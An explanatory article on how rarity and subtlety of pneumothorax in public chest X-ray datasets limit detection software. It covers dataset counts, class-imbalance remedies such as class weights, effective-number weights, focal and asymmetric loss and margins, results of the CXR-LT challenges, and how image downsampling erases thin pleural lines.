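# Rare and subtle findings in chest X-ray training data: how they limit detection and how dataset coverage is assessed

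## Chest X-rays, pneumothorax and the datasets that train detection software

Software that reads chest X-rays learns from large collections of images, each with labels such as "pneumothorax" or "pleural effusion". It is mainly used to move urgent images to the front of a radiologist's queue and to offer a second reading. It is best at detecting abnormalities that appear often and clearly in its training images, and worse at those with few examples or only faint ones. A larger collection does not always fix this, because it may only add more of the same kinds of case. Pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, is a good test of the problem because some public collections contain thousands of examples and others fewer than a hundred, and because the condition ranges from the collapse of a whole lung to a rim of air a few millimetres wide.

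### How a chest X-ray flattens the chest

An X-ray tube sends a beam through the body to a flat detector. Bone absorbs much of the beam and appears white, air absorbs very little and appears nearly black, and the heart, blood vessels and fluid fall in between. Each point of the image records the total absorption along one straight line through the chest, so a rib at the back, a vessel in the middle and a rib at the front add up in the same spot, and the image does not show which lay in front. On a frontal image, the ribs and the mediastinum (the central compartment that contains the heart and great vessels) cover more than 40% of the lung, and disease behind them may change the shade of grey too little for anyone to notice. Computed tomography (CT) avoids the overlap by reconstructing the chest in slices, but it costs more and exposes the patient to more radiation, so the plain X-ray usually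 comes first.

The patient's position also changes the image. In the standard postero-anterior view, the patient stands facing the detector and the beam enters through the back. Patients too ill to stand have an antero-posterior image, often taken at the bedside with a mobile machine, in which the beam enters through the front. Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019) explain in *PadChest* how these differences affect interpretation. The heart sits towards the front of the chest, so the antero-posterior view magnifies its shadow and can make a normal heart look enlarged. Fluid around the lung settles at the base of the chest with a curved upper edge when the patient is upright, but spreads out behind the lung and appears as a general haze when the patient lies down. Radiologists identify the view before they interpret the image.

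### What a pneumothorax looks like

Two thin membranes, the pleura, line the outside of the lung and the inside of the chest wall, and normally they touch. If air gets between them, through a leak in the lung or a wound in the chest, the elastic lung shrinks away from the wall. In an upright patient the air rises to the top of the chest, and the edge of the lung shows as a fine white line, the pleural line, with air on both sides. The branching shadows of the lung's blood vessels, which radiologists call lung markings, extend to this line but not past it. Both signs matter because a fold of skin or the edge of the shoulder blade can also produce a line across the upper chest, but lung markings normally continue past those.

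A patient lying on their back gives a different image. The highest part of the chest is now the front, near the heart and the diaphragm, and the air collects there. Much of it lies in front of the lung and not beside it, so the beam passes through air and lung together and often produces no pleural line at all. The reader has to rely on indirect signs:

- an unusually deep, dark angle between the ribs and the diaphragm, known as the deep sulcus sign;
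- a dark patch over the lower chest or upper abdomen;
- a heart border or diaphragm that looks sharper than it should, sometimes with a double outline.

These are easy to overlook, and they occur in patients for whom a missed diagnosis is most dangerous, such as those who are on a ventilator or have just been in a car crash.

Doctors measure the size of a pneumothorax in several ways. The British Thoracic Society's 2010 guideline classifies it as large when the gap between the lung edge and the chest wall exceeds 2 cm at the level of the hilum, where the airways and vessels enter the lung. The volume of a lung varies roughly with the cube of its width, so if the lung has shrunk to 8 cm in a chest cavity 10 cm wide, the air fills (10³ − 8³) / 10³, or about 49%, of that side. A 1 cm gap in the same chest means about 27%. The American College of Chest Physicians, in its 2001 consensus statement,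 set the threshold at 3 cm, measured from the top of the lung to the top of the chest cavity. On CT, trauma surgeons commonly use a 35 mm rule. If the widest pocket of air, measured at right angles to the chest wall, is 35 mm or less and the patient is stable, they may watch and wait before inserting a drain.

Size categories cannot be converted from one of these rules to another. A pneumothorax with a 3.5 cm cap of air at the top and 1 cm at the side is large under the American rule and small under the British one. The word "small" in a radiology report or research paper is therefore ambiguous unless the writer gives the measurement. Size also matters less in treatment decisions than it used to, since the British society's 2023 guideline starts from the patient's symptoms and risk factors. It still matters a great deal for detection software, because a narrower rim of air leaves less to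 detect on the image.

### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a program that takes in an image and gives a score for each finding. A finding is an abnormality or device that is visible on the X-ray and named in a label. Most chest X-ray classifiers are neural networks, which contain millions of adjustable numbers called weights. In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier in a way that is still typical, using the dataset of the same name from Stanford Hospital.

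They reduced each image to 320 × 320 pixels (a chest X-ray usually has around 2,000 × 3,000) and fed the images to the network 16 at a time. For each image the network produced 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each label, which serve as estimated probabilities. A formula called the loss then compared the scores with the labels. If *p* is the score for a finding, the loss adds −log *p* when the finding is labelled present and −log(1 − *p*) when it is labelled absent. For an image labelled with pneumothorax, a score of 0.9 adds about 0.11 and a score of 0.1 adds about 2.30. After each batch, an optimisation routine adjusted the network's weights to lower the loss. Training went through the whole collection three times. When an examination had more than one view, the final score for each finding was the highest across the views.

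A radiologist may write that a pneumothorax "cannot be excluded", and CheXpert labels such cases as uncertain rather than present or absent. The Stanford group compared five ways of handling these labels in training. The simplest leaves them out of the training loss. The others count them all as positive, count them all as negative, treat "uncertain" as a third class, or replace them with a first network's predictions for a second round of training. No single method worked best for every finding.

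Instead of training a whole network for each task, many developers now begin with a foundation model, a large network that others have trained on a huge number of images, often without any disease labels. The model turns each X-ray into an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers in which similar images lie close together. The developer then needs labelled images only to fit a small classifier on top. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, compared 18 public models that can be used this way. The approach saves a great deal of computing, but the developer still needs correctly labelled images, and the classifier can learn only from the cases they include.

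Either way, the output is a score, and someone has to choose a threshold above which the program raises an alert to turn that score into the decision a hospital needs. With a lower threshold, the program catches more cases but also raises more false alarms.

### Measuring performance

The usual measures are easiest to follow with an invented example of ten X-rays, two with a pneumothorax and eight without. A classifier scores the two pneumothorax cases 0.9 and 0.4, and the other eight 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

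Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the program detects, and specificity is the share of images without the finding that it correctly labels negative. At a threshold of 0.55, the program flags two images, one of them a true case. Its sensitivity is 1 in 2, or 50%, and its specificity is 7 in 8, or 87.5%. If the hospital lowers the threshold to 0.35, the program flags four images, sensitivity rises to 100% and specificity falls to 75%.

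Both figures depend on the threshold, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The example has 2 × 8 = 16 such pairs. The positive image at 0.9 scores higher than all eight negatives and the one at 0.4 scores higher than six, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1.

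Average precision also depends on the ranking. For each true case, it measures the share of true cases among that image and those with higher scores, then averages these shares. If there are two true cases, ranked first and fourth, the shares are 1 in 1 and 2 in 4, so the average precision is 0.75.

If pneumothorax were less common, and the hospital had ten times as many negative images with the same spread of scores, there would still be two true cases but 80 negatives. Sensitivity and specificity would not change at either threshold, and the AUROC would still be 0.875. But the second true case would come after 20 false ones, so at the lower threshold a radiologist would open 22 flagged images to find two pneumothoraces. Precision at that point would drop to 2 in 22, and average precision would fall to about 0.55. Only the prevalence, the share of images in a dataset that have the finding,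 would have changed. Software can therefore have a high AUROC for an uncommon finding and still produce many false alarms, so a paper on such findings ought to report both AUROC and average precision.

The figures are also unreliable when there are few true cases. In the example, missing one pneumothorax lowers sensitivity by 50 points. Real test sets can have few cases too. According to *Structured dataset documentation* (Garbin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2021), only 8 of the 234 images in the CheXpert validation set show a pneumothorax. The test set of VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection, contains 18 such images. A program that found 15 of those 18 would have a measured sensitivity of 83%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 59% to 96%, which is too wide to show whether the program is useful or poor.

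### The public datasets and their pneumothorax counts

Most published work on chest X-ray software draws on five public datasets. They differ in where the images come from and, above all, in how the images were labeled.

ChestX-ray14 comes from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) describes its first version, which covered eight findings on images from 1992 to 2015. The team labeled the images by running text-mining software over the radiologists' written reports, with rules to catch negations such as "clear of pneumothorax", and nobody looked at the images again. These report-derived labels carry over anything the radiologist left out or the software misread. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR also have report-derived labels. CheXpert covers inpatients and outpatients at Stanford from 2002 to 2017. MIMIC-CXR covers emergency department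 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) released it with labels from two text-mining programs in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*.

PadChest, from a hospital in Alicante, Spain, has the most detailed label vocabulary, with 174 findings and 19 diagnoses. Physicians labelled about a quarter of its reports by hand, and a neural network trained on their labels labelled the rest. For *VinDr-CXR*, Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2020) had 17 radiologists label 18,000 images from two hospitals in Hanoi, working from the images instead of the reports and drawing boxes around abnormalities. Three radiologists independently read each training image, and the labels for each test image are the consensus of five. VinDr-CXR is much the smallest of the five datasets and contains only postero-anterior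 images of adults, so it provides almost no information on how a pneumothorax looks in a patient lying down.

The pneumothorax counts below come from Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, who applied the same rules to all five datasets and kept only frontal images.

| Dataset | Origin | Images in full dataset | Source of labels | Frontal images with pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Stanford, USA | 224,316 | Software reading reports | 16,277 (10%) |
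| MIMIC-CXR | Boston, USA | 377,110 | Software reading reports | 11,235 (5%) |
| ChestX-ray14 | National Institutes of Health, USA | 112,120 | Software reading reports | 5,302 (5%) |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 160,868 | Physicians and software reading reports | 416 (0.4%) |
| VinDr-CXR | Hanoi, Vietnam | 18,000 | Radiologists reading images | 76 (0.4%) |

Other publications give different numbers for the same datasets, mostly because they count different things. For CheXpert, Irvin and colleagues report 17,313 positive studies, where a study is one examination that may include a frontal and a side view. Garbin and colleagues count 19,448 positive images, including side views. The figure of 16,277 is lower because it excludes all side views, as well as frontal images with an uncertain label for any of five other findings. The literature review *Automatic Diagnosis of Pneumothorax from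 Chest Radiographs* (2020) lists 9,317 positive images for MIMIC-CXR, but in the original paper by Johnson and colleagues that number refers to studies. Labelling also affects the counts. The first version of ChestX-ray14 had 2,793 pneumothorax labels. The current version has nearly twice as many but only 3% more images, which suggests that most of the increase came from a change in the labelling.

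None of these figures are patient counts. Hospitals X-ray their sickest patients repeatedly, and in CheXpert the 5% of patients with more than ten images account for 29% of all images.

Datasets of similar size can contain very different numbers of pneumothoraces. PadChest and ChestX-ray14 each have about 110,000 frontal images, but ChestX-ray14 has 13 times as many with a pneumothorax. Bustos and colleagues attribute such gaps between institutions partly to differences in disease burden and partly to selection, since PadChest includes only examinations with a retrievable report. Differences in the kind of patient probably explain much of the rest. More than half of the CheXpert studies mention a tube, pacemaker or other support device, which suggests a hospital population in which pneumothorax often follows a procedure. The proportion is 60% among CheXpert's pneumothorax images, and some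 of those devices will be chest drains, which a classifier can learn to detect instead of the pneumothorax itself.

A dataset can also contain many examples of a finding without anyone having tested how well a model trained on them detects it. Irvin and colleagues compared their best model with three radiologists on five findings, chosen for clinical importance and prevalence. Pneumothorax was not one of them, although CheXpert has more examples of it than any of the other four datasets.

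A pneumothorax classifier trained on X-rays from one hospital can perform worse on those from another. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained pneumothorax classifiers on the Boston images and tested them on all five datasets. Averaged over 18 foundation models, the AUROC was 0.777 on other Boston patients, 0.741 on both ChestX-ray14 and VinDr-CXR, 0.681 on PadChest and 0.679 on CheXpert. The classifiers' only input was how closely each X-ray resembled 1,024 reference images chosen for four other findings, so the drop between hospitals matters more here than the low scores. The five datasets differ in scanners, labelling practice and patients, and the experiment cannot show which of these caused the drop.

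PadChest's detailed labels leave out severity, and CheXpert uses one pneumothorax label for both a collapsed lung and a sliver of air. A finding is what the label names, and a phenotype is one recognisable form of that finding, such as a small pneumothorax at the top of the chest in an upright patient or a large one in a patient lying down with a drain in place. A finding or phenotype is rare when the dataset has few examples of it and subtle when it is hard to see on the image. A completely collapsed lung would be rare in VinDr-CXR but obvious to any radiologist, while a 5 mm rim of air is subtle even in CheXpert, which has 16,277 pneumothorax-positive images.

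## Rare findings: what too few examples do to a classifier

About one in 280 images in PadChest shows a pneumothorax. This shortage lowers the scores that a classifier trained on the dataset gives to true cases, and limits what it can learn about how a pneumothorax looks. The two problems usually occur together but need different solutions. A hospital can correct low scores by lowering the alert threshold, but no threshold will make up for training on too few kinds of case.

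### Low scores from a low starting probability

Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, trained pneumothorax classifiers on 86,460 PadChest images, of which 306 had a pneumothorax label. Before anyone looks at an image from this set, the best estimate of its chance of showing a pneumothorax is 0.35%, or odds of about 1 to 282.

Suppose the image shows a faint line near the top of the chest, and such a line is 30 times as common in images with a pneumothorax as in images without one. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 281 by 30, which gives 30 to 281, a probability of about 10%. The probability would pass one half only if the evidence favoured pneumothorax by more than about 281 to 1. A completely collapsed lung may be strong enough evidence, but a faint line rarely is.

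A well-trained network gives roughly these probabilities, because the ordinary training loss is lowest when the scores match the true frequencies. A score of 10% for the image with the faint line is therefore correct, and the mistake is to apply a 50% threshold to it. A 5% threshold would flag the image, along with every other image in which the evidence favours disease by more than about 15 to 1. It would also produce many false alarms, since about nine in ten of the images that score 10% will have no pneumothorax.

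### Too little variation to learn from

A few hundred images may also miss some of the ways a pneumothorax can appear. If one pneumothorax in 50 appeared as, say, a dark patch over the upper abdomen in a patient lying down, a set of 306 would contain about six examples. If the proportion were one in 300, there would be a 36% chance that the set contained none. Repeat X-rays of the same patients reduce the variety further, since five images of one patient's chest differ much less than images of five patients.

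A network with millions of weights can fit 306 positive images without learning much that applies to new patients. It may memorise incidental details or learn only the most common form of the finding. Some true cases then score below many healthy ones, so the AUROC will be low. Moving the threshold cannot fix this because it does not change the order of the scores.

### Making rare images count for more

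The simplest remedy is a class weight. If the developer multiplies the loss for every pneumothorax image by 281.5, the number of negatives per positive, the 306 positive images count for as much in total as the 86,154 negative ones. With this weight, the loss for the image with the faint line is lowest at a score of 30/31, or about 97%, instead of 10%. In a perfectly trained network, the weight would only raise the scores without changing their order, which is equivalent to lowering the threshold from 50% to 0.35%.

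Real networks are not perfectly trained, so weighting positive images more heavily can also change what they learn, for better or worse. With batches of 16 images, about 17 batches in 18 contain no pneumothorax. The remaining one usually contains a single positive image that counts as much as 281 others, which can make training erratic.

Resampling changes how often the network sees an image. To balance the classes, a developer could oversample, showing each of the 306 positives about 281 times for every showing of a negative, or undersample, keeping 306 negatives and discarding the other 85,848. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019) explain in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* that repeating images slows training and encourages memorisation, while discarding them removes material from which the network could learn general features.

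A milder version, repeat-factor sampling, shows an image √(*T*/*f*) times in each pass through the data, where *f* is the share of images with the finding and *T* is a cut-off the developer sets. With *T* at 10%, each pneumothorax image would appear about five times. But many X-rays have more than one finding, so repeating an image for its pneumothorax also repeats any chest drain or pleural effusion in the same image.

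#### The effective-number formula

Cui and colleagues also proposed a way to choose weights less extreme than 281. They divide all the ways a finding can appear into *N* patches and treat each image as covering one. If earlier images cover *E* patches, the chance that a new image repeats one of them and adds nothing is *E*/*N*. The first image therefore adds 1 to the expected coverage, the second adds *b*, the third *b*², and so on, where *b* = (*N* − 1)/*N*. The sum for *n* images is (1 − *b*ⁿ)/(1 − *b*), which they call the effective number of samples. They weight each class in proportion to one divided by its effective number.

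For the PadChest counts, the formula gives these results:

| *b* | Assumed number of patches (*N*) | Effective number, 306 positives | Effective number, 86,154 negatives | Weight of a positive relative to a negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 264 | 1,000 | 3.8 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 301 | 9,998 | 33 |
| 0.99999 | 100,000 | 306 | 57,700 | 189 |
| Close to 1 | No limit | 306 | 86,154 | 282 |

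The weight depends heavily on *b*, which developers generally choose by trial and error. Cui and colleagues tested several values on collections of small everyday photographs from which they had removed images to create a long tail. With ten categories, 0.9999 worked best. With 100 categories and an imbalance of 200 to 1, the same value raised the error rate to 74.5%, compared with 65.2% without weights.

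The name "effective number" can also mislead readers about what a dataset contains, because the formula uses only the number of images. At *b* = 0.9999, it gives 301 for 306 X-rays, whether they come from 306 patients or ten.

#### Asymmetric loss and margins

The asymmetric loss weights each image according to how well the network already handles it. It builds on the focal loss, which multiplies an image's loss by (1 − *q*)^γ, where *q* is the network's score for the correct answer. *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (2026) notes that the focal loss equals the ordinary loss when γ is 0. A larger γ shrinks the contribution of images that the network already classifies well. The asymmetric loss uses a larger exponent for negatives than for positives.

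Suppose early in training the network scores every image 0.1. Under the ordinary loss, the 306 positives add 2.30 each, or about 705 in total. The 86,154 negatives add only 0.105 each but about 9,080 in total, so they dominate. With exponents of 1 for positives and 6 for negatives, the positives add about 634 and all the negatives together add less than 0.01. A negative image with a score of 0.9 would still add 1.22, so training concentrates on missed cases and false alarms.

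This causes problems when labels are wrong. If a report left out a pneumothorax, the image enters training as a negative, and a good network will give it a high score. The loss then gives this apparent error a large weight. Cui and colleagues warn that methods that favour hard examples can end up favouring mislabelled ones.

A margin makes the target for positives harder to reach. The network produces a raw score, which can be any number, and then converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. During training, the developer subtracts a fixed amount, the margin, from the raw score whenever the finding is present. With a margin of 1, a positive image that would have scored 50% is treated as if it had scored 27%, and its loss rises from 0.69 to 1.31. The network must therefore push positive images further from the boundary. The margin is not subtracted when the software is in use, which leaves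 some room for error on positive cases.

#### Why these methods do not add information

All of these methods work with the same 306 images. Weights and exponents change how much each image counts, resampling changes how often it appears, and a margin changes how high it has to score. If none of the 306 shows a pneumothorax in a patient lying down, the network cannot learn that phenotype from them, even with a weight of 281. Developers often flip, rotate or rescale training images, but this does not turn an X-ray of an upright patient into one of a patient lying down. Sourget and colleagues weighted their positives by the ratio of negatives to positives and still reached an AUROC of only 0.796. It fell to 0.546 with 36 positives, although those 36 also came from a single scanner.

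Images from other sources can supply some of the missing variety. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), small classifiers using a pretrained model's features reached an AUROC of 0.875 for pneumothorax on PadChest. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different test sets, and the second had few positive cases and wide confidence intervals.

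### A direct comparison of the remedies

Holste, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Tailed Classification of Thorax Diseases on Chest X-Ray*, compared the main remedies under identical training conditions. They used single-label frontal images from ChestX-ray14 and MIMIC-CXR, and added five rare findings from the reports. Class sizes ranged from 7 to about 53,000 training images.

On ChestX-ray14, a network trained with the ordinary loss correctly classified 1.7% of test images from the three rarest classes. A margin loss with class weights that took effect only late in training did best on those classes, at 30.8%, while focal loss by itself hardly helped. The method with the highest average accuracy across common, medium and rare classes trained the whole network on the original data, then retrained only the final layer on balanced samples. It raised average accuracy from 16.4% to 36.9%.

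Those figures come from a test set with 30 images of each class, which understates how many alerts would be false when a finding is rare. The team also tested on 20,279 images with the classes in their natural proportions and reported the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of alerts that are correct. On that set, the two-stage method scored 0.138 and the ordinary loss 0.131, while effective-number weights scored highest of all the methods, at 0.177. On MIMIC-CXR, the two-stage method had a lower F1 score than the ordinary loss, 0.170 against 0.183. A lower threshold would therefore probably also have produced much of the improvement on the balanced test set.

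### The CXR-LT challenges of 2023 and 2024

CXR-LT, short for "chest X-ray, long-tailed", is a series of public competitions on this problem. The organisers release labelled training images, and teams submit scores for test images whose labels they cannot see. The ranking depends on average precision, averaged over all findings with equal weight, so a finding with 20 test cases counts as much as one with 20,000.

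*Towards long-tailed, multi-label disease classification from chest X-ray* (Holste, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes the first round, which used all of MIMIC-CXR, labelled for 26 findings. The rarest appeared in about 0.2% of cases. The organisers put 70% of the images in the training set and 20% in the test set, and kept each patient's images in the same set. The winning team pretrained its network on three other public datasets, combined the frontal and side views of each examination, and used a weighted asymmetric loss. Its average precision was 0.843 for pleural effusion, one of the most common findings, and 0.034 for lung lesions.

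The second round kept the same images and extended the list to 45 findings, 40 of them with training labels. According to Lin, Holste and colleagues (2025), in *CXR-LT 2024*, the best mean average precision was 0.281, compared with 0.372 the year before. The longer list explains the drop, because the leading teams still scored about 0.37 on the 26 original findings. The winner's results by frequency were:

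- 0.567 for findings in more than 10% of training images;
- 0.263 for findings in 1% to 10%;
- 0.136 for findings in less than 1%.

Not all of this decline is due to poorer learning, since average precision falls with prevalence even when a classifier learns equally well. A random ranking scores about the prevalence of the finding, which is 0.002 for a finding present in 0.2% of images, so 0.136 in the rarest group is far above chance.

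The four leading teams scored between 0.125 and 0.136 on the rarest group, although they handled rarity differently. Three used weighted losses, and the winner trained on 100 computer-generated images for each rare finding.

In both rounds, software extracted the test labels from radiology reports. The organisers checked only a small additional set by hand, rereading 406 reports.

### The 2026 challenge

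The third round switched to PadChest. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, report that teams trained on 142,928 images with report-derived labels for 30 findings, one of which was "normal". The test set had 1,400 frontal images with radiologist-reviewed labels, and no patient appeared in both sets. Teams could also use networks pretrained on other data, so the results compare complete systems and cannot isolate the effect of a particular loss function.

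*Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-Ray Classification* (2026), the winning team's paper, describes combining most of the remedies. The team took a network pretrained on MIMIC-CXR and trained it with effective-number weights (*b* = 0.9999), a margin for positives and repeat-factor sampling with an upper limit. For each test image, the team averaged the scores of two trained versions of the network over several slightly altered copies of the image.

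The winner's mean average precision was 0.585 (95% confidence interval 0.540 to 0.621). Its AUROC was 0.926, but its recall (sensitivity) was 0.296. Averaged over the 30 findings, the system ranked true cases above most negatives but detected fewer than a third of the true cases.

The difference comes from the threshold, which *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a shorter report on the same competition, gives as 0.5 for every finding. Even with the weights and the extra sampling, most true cases scored below that. The winning team probably made this worse by multiplying the score of each abnormality by (1 − *p*)^0.5, where *p* is the score for "normal", to suppress false alarms. If an image scored 0.5 for "normal" and 0.6 for pneumothorax, the pneumothorax score would fall to 0.42 and the system would miss the case. The third-placed team had a lower mean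 average precision, 0.460, but a recall of 0.505 and the best F1 score of any team. A hospital that installed the winning system would need to set a separate threshold for each finding, using its own images.

Dong and colleagues also grouped the findings by frequency. The table shows the mean average precision of the six teams whose methods they describe, by final rank:

| Frequency of finding | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
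|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 0.873 | 0.870 | 0.835 | 0.852 | 0.796 | 0.780 |
| Common (over 10%) | 0.734 | 0.736 | 0.695 | 0.690 | 0.661 | 0.568 |
| Medium (1% to 10%) | 0.484 | 0.489 | 0.424 | 0.429 | 0.384 | 0.281 |
| Rare (0.1% to 1%) | 0.468 | 0.455 | 0.435 | 0.359 | 0.368 | 0.157 |
| Very rare (under 0.1%) | 0.826 | 0.328 | 0.381 | 0.347 | 0.258 | 0.038 |

Every team did much worse on medium-frequency findings than on common ones. Most teams' scores dropped only slightly further for the rare group, and some of the less common labels are for objects that are easy to see, such as a central venous catheter. The winner's score of 0.826 for the very rare group does not fit this pattern, since it is higher than the winner's score for common findings and more than twice any other team's score for the very rare group.

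### When one image decides the score

The very rare group has six findings: pneumothorax, hydropneumothorax (air and fluid together in the pleural space), emphysema, subcutaneous emphysema (air under the skin), pneumoperitoneum (free air in the abdomen) and azygos lobe (a harmless variation in the shape of the lung). Pneumothorax is an odd member because about 0.4% of PadChest's frontal images have that label, and it is not clear how the organisers assigned it to the group.

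When a finding has only one positive image in the test set, average precision is one divided by that image's rank. The score is 1.000 if the image ranks first, 0.500 if it ranks second and 0.100 if it ranks tenth. The six teams' scores for hydropneumothorax were 1.000, 0.013, 0.003, 0.167, 0.009 and 0.008, which fit a single positive image. The winner ranked that image first out of 1,400. The fourth-placed team ranked it sixth, the second-placed team about 77th, and the third-placed team somewhere around 330th.

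A rank of 77th out of 1,400 puts the image ahead of about 95% of the negatives, so the AUROC for hydropneumothorax would be about 0.95, while the average precision is 0.013. Both numbers depend on one patient's X-ray, so they are weak evidence of how a system would handle the finding in general.

This also affects the competition's overall result. Each finding contributes one thirtieth of the final score, and the winner beat the second-placed team by 0.103. The single hydropneumothorax image accounts for about a third of that lead, and the six very rare findings together for nearly all of it. On the other 24 findings, the winner averaged 0.525 and the second-placed team 0.522.

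The winner's advantage on rare findings may still be real, since its method emphasized them so heavily, but the test set has too few positive cases to tell. Scores for pneumothorax are similarly unstable. The winner scored 0.608 and the second-placed team 0.143, but the fourth-placed team, which had started from a network pretrained on more than 700,000 chest X-rays, scored highest at 0.689.

The published confidence interval does not reveal the problem. To calculate it, Dong and colleagues drew 1,000 new test sets at random from the original images, with repeats allowed, and scored each one. The hydropneumothorax image is missing from about 37% of such draws, and the organisers left a finding out of the average when it had no positive cases. In all the other draws, the winning system still ranks that image first and scores 1.000 on the finding. Only more positive test cases can show how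 the system would rank a different patient with the same condition.

### Findings with no labels at all

Lin and colleagues cite an estimate that radiology has more than 4,500 distinct findings, so any list of labels will leave most of them out. The 2024 and 2026 challenges therefore included a separate test on findings for which teams had no training labels. The 2026 test covered six: adenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), bulla (a large air space in the lung), goitre, infarction, osteopenia (low bone density) and scoliosis.

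The leading teams used vision-language models, which learn from X-rays paired with text and place both in the same embedding space. To score an image for scoliosis, the winning team measured how close the image's embedding was to the embeddings of several short descriptions of scoliosis. This method requires no labelled examples of the condition.

The winner had a mean average precision of 0.432 and an AUROC of 0.807. The first figure is not comparable with the 0.129 that won the equivalent test in 2024, because the 2026 test set contained 384 images, all with at least one of the six findings, whereas the 2024 set had 78,946 images in natural proportions. Scoliosis was present in 273 of the 384 images, so a random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.71 for it, and the winner scored 0.878. Over all six findings, a random ranking would average about 0.17, which is what three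 teams in the final table scored, with an AUROC of 0.50.

The winner did clearly better than chance on bulla (0.640) and goitre (0.617), each present in about 9% of the images. It scored 0.023 on infarction, which had only three positive cases. At the fixed threshold, its recall over the six findings was 0.102, so low scores were an even worse problem here than for the labelled findings.

The models may also have encountered these conditions without labels. The rules prohibited supervised training on images of the six findings but allowed models pretrained on medical images and text. The winning team's model had learned from MIMIC-CXR images and their reports, and radiologists would have mentioned scoliosis and goitre in some of those reports.

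## Subtle findings: why small pneumothoraces are missed

Weighting and resampling help only if an abnormality leaves a mark on the image that a network can learn. A small pneumothorax may leave one thin line or nothing. Doctors also miss small pneumothoraces far more often than large ones, so a shortage of training examples probably does not fully explain the software's errors.

### What makes a finding faint

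A pneumothorax looks only slightly darker than the surrounding lung because air absorbs only a little less of the beam than lung does. At the energies hospitals use for chest X-rays, a centimetre of soft tissue removes roughly 18% of the beam. Inflated lung is about a quarter as dense, so a centimetre of it removes about 5%. Replacing that centimetre of lung with air lets about 5% more of the beam reach the detector, and replacing 3 mm lets through about 1.5% more. The actual contrast is often lower because the air compresses the lung and makes it slightly denser. A rib crossing the same area can easily change the brightness more than the pneumothorax does.

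The pleural line is easier to see than the air beside it. The membrane around the lung is only about 0.2 mm thick, but at the side of the lung the beam runs along it instead of straight through. For a lung edge with a radius of 80 mm, the longest path through the membrane is 2√(2 × 80 × 0.2), or about 11 mm, which is enough to produce a thin white line. In a patient lying down, the lung surface under the air faces the beam, so the beam crosses only 0.2 mm of membrane and produces no line.

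Other structures can hide the pleural line or, like skin folds, look like it. At the top of the chest, the line runs among the collarbone and upper ribs, whose edges can obscure it or be mistaken for it.

A small pneumothorax is also easier to miss because it takes up little of the image. A 5 mm rim of air that follows the lung edge for 10 cm covers 500 mm², or about 0.4% of an image 356 mm square, while an enlarged heart changes a much larger area.

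### What shrinking the image removes

Developers usually reduce chest X-rays to 224 × 224 pixels before training, mainly to save computing. An image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels has about 21 times as many pixels. On a common detector size, 14 inches (about 356 mm) wide, each pixel covers 356 / 224 = 1.6 mm at the reduced size, compared with 0.35 mm at 1,024 pixels. Bustos and colleagues report an average of 0.16 mm for the original PadChest images.

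| Image width in pixels | Width of one pixel | Pixels across a 5 mm rim of air | Pixels across a 1 mm pleural line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 1.59 mm | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| 320 | 1.11 mm | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 512 | 0.70 mm | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,024 | 0.35 mm | 14.4 | 2.9 |
| About 2,225 (original) | 0.16 mm | 31 | 6.3 |

Shrinking an image averages the brightness of neighbouring pixels. A 1 mm line that falls inside one 1.6 mm pixel keeps 63% of its contrast. If the line falls evenly across two pixels, each pixel shows about 31% of the contrast, so a line that was 5% brighter than its surroundings may end up less than 2% brighter.

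Some small findings can still be detected after an image is shrunk. In *Deep learning classification of chest x-ray images* (2020), a network correctly classified an X-ray with a lung nodule (a small round spot) after the image was reduced from 2,828 × 2,320 pixels to 320 × 320. The network would probably miss nodules smaller than 10 × 10 pixels in the original, because they shrink to little more than one pixel. Its AUROC was 0.73 for nodules and 0.92 for an enlarged heart.

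*Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance* (2023) compares image sizes from 64 to 1,024 pixels. The largest size gave the best average result and the best result for 11 of 14 findings. Earlier work by Sabottke and Spieler, which tested sizes only up to 600 pixels, had suggested that 448 was enough. The pneumothorax result combines cases of all sizes, so it doesn't show whether the small ones account for the gain. The case for using high resolution to detect them therefore still rests partly on the arithmetic above.

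The effect of image resolution is hard to isolate from leaderboard results. Dong and colleagues list the image sizes that the leading teams used in the CXR-LT 2026 challenge. The team with the largest images, at 768 pixels, had the best average precision for pneumothorax (0.689), and the team with the smallest, at 224 pixels, had the worst (0.013). But the three teams that used 512 pixels scored 0.608, 0.143 and 0.076, and the 768-pixel team had also pretrained its model extensively on chest X-rays.

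### A test against CT

Many studies of detection software treat a radiologist's reading of the X-ray as the truth. If the radiologist overlooked a pneumothorax, the chest counts as healthy, and software that also misses it is scored as correct. Using CT as the reference avoids most of this problem because CT shows air that the X-ray does not.

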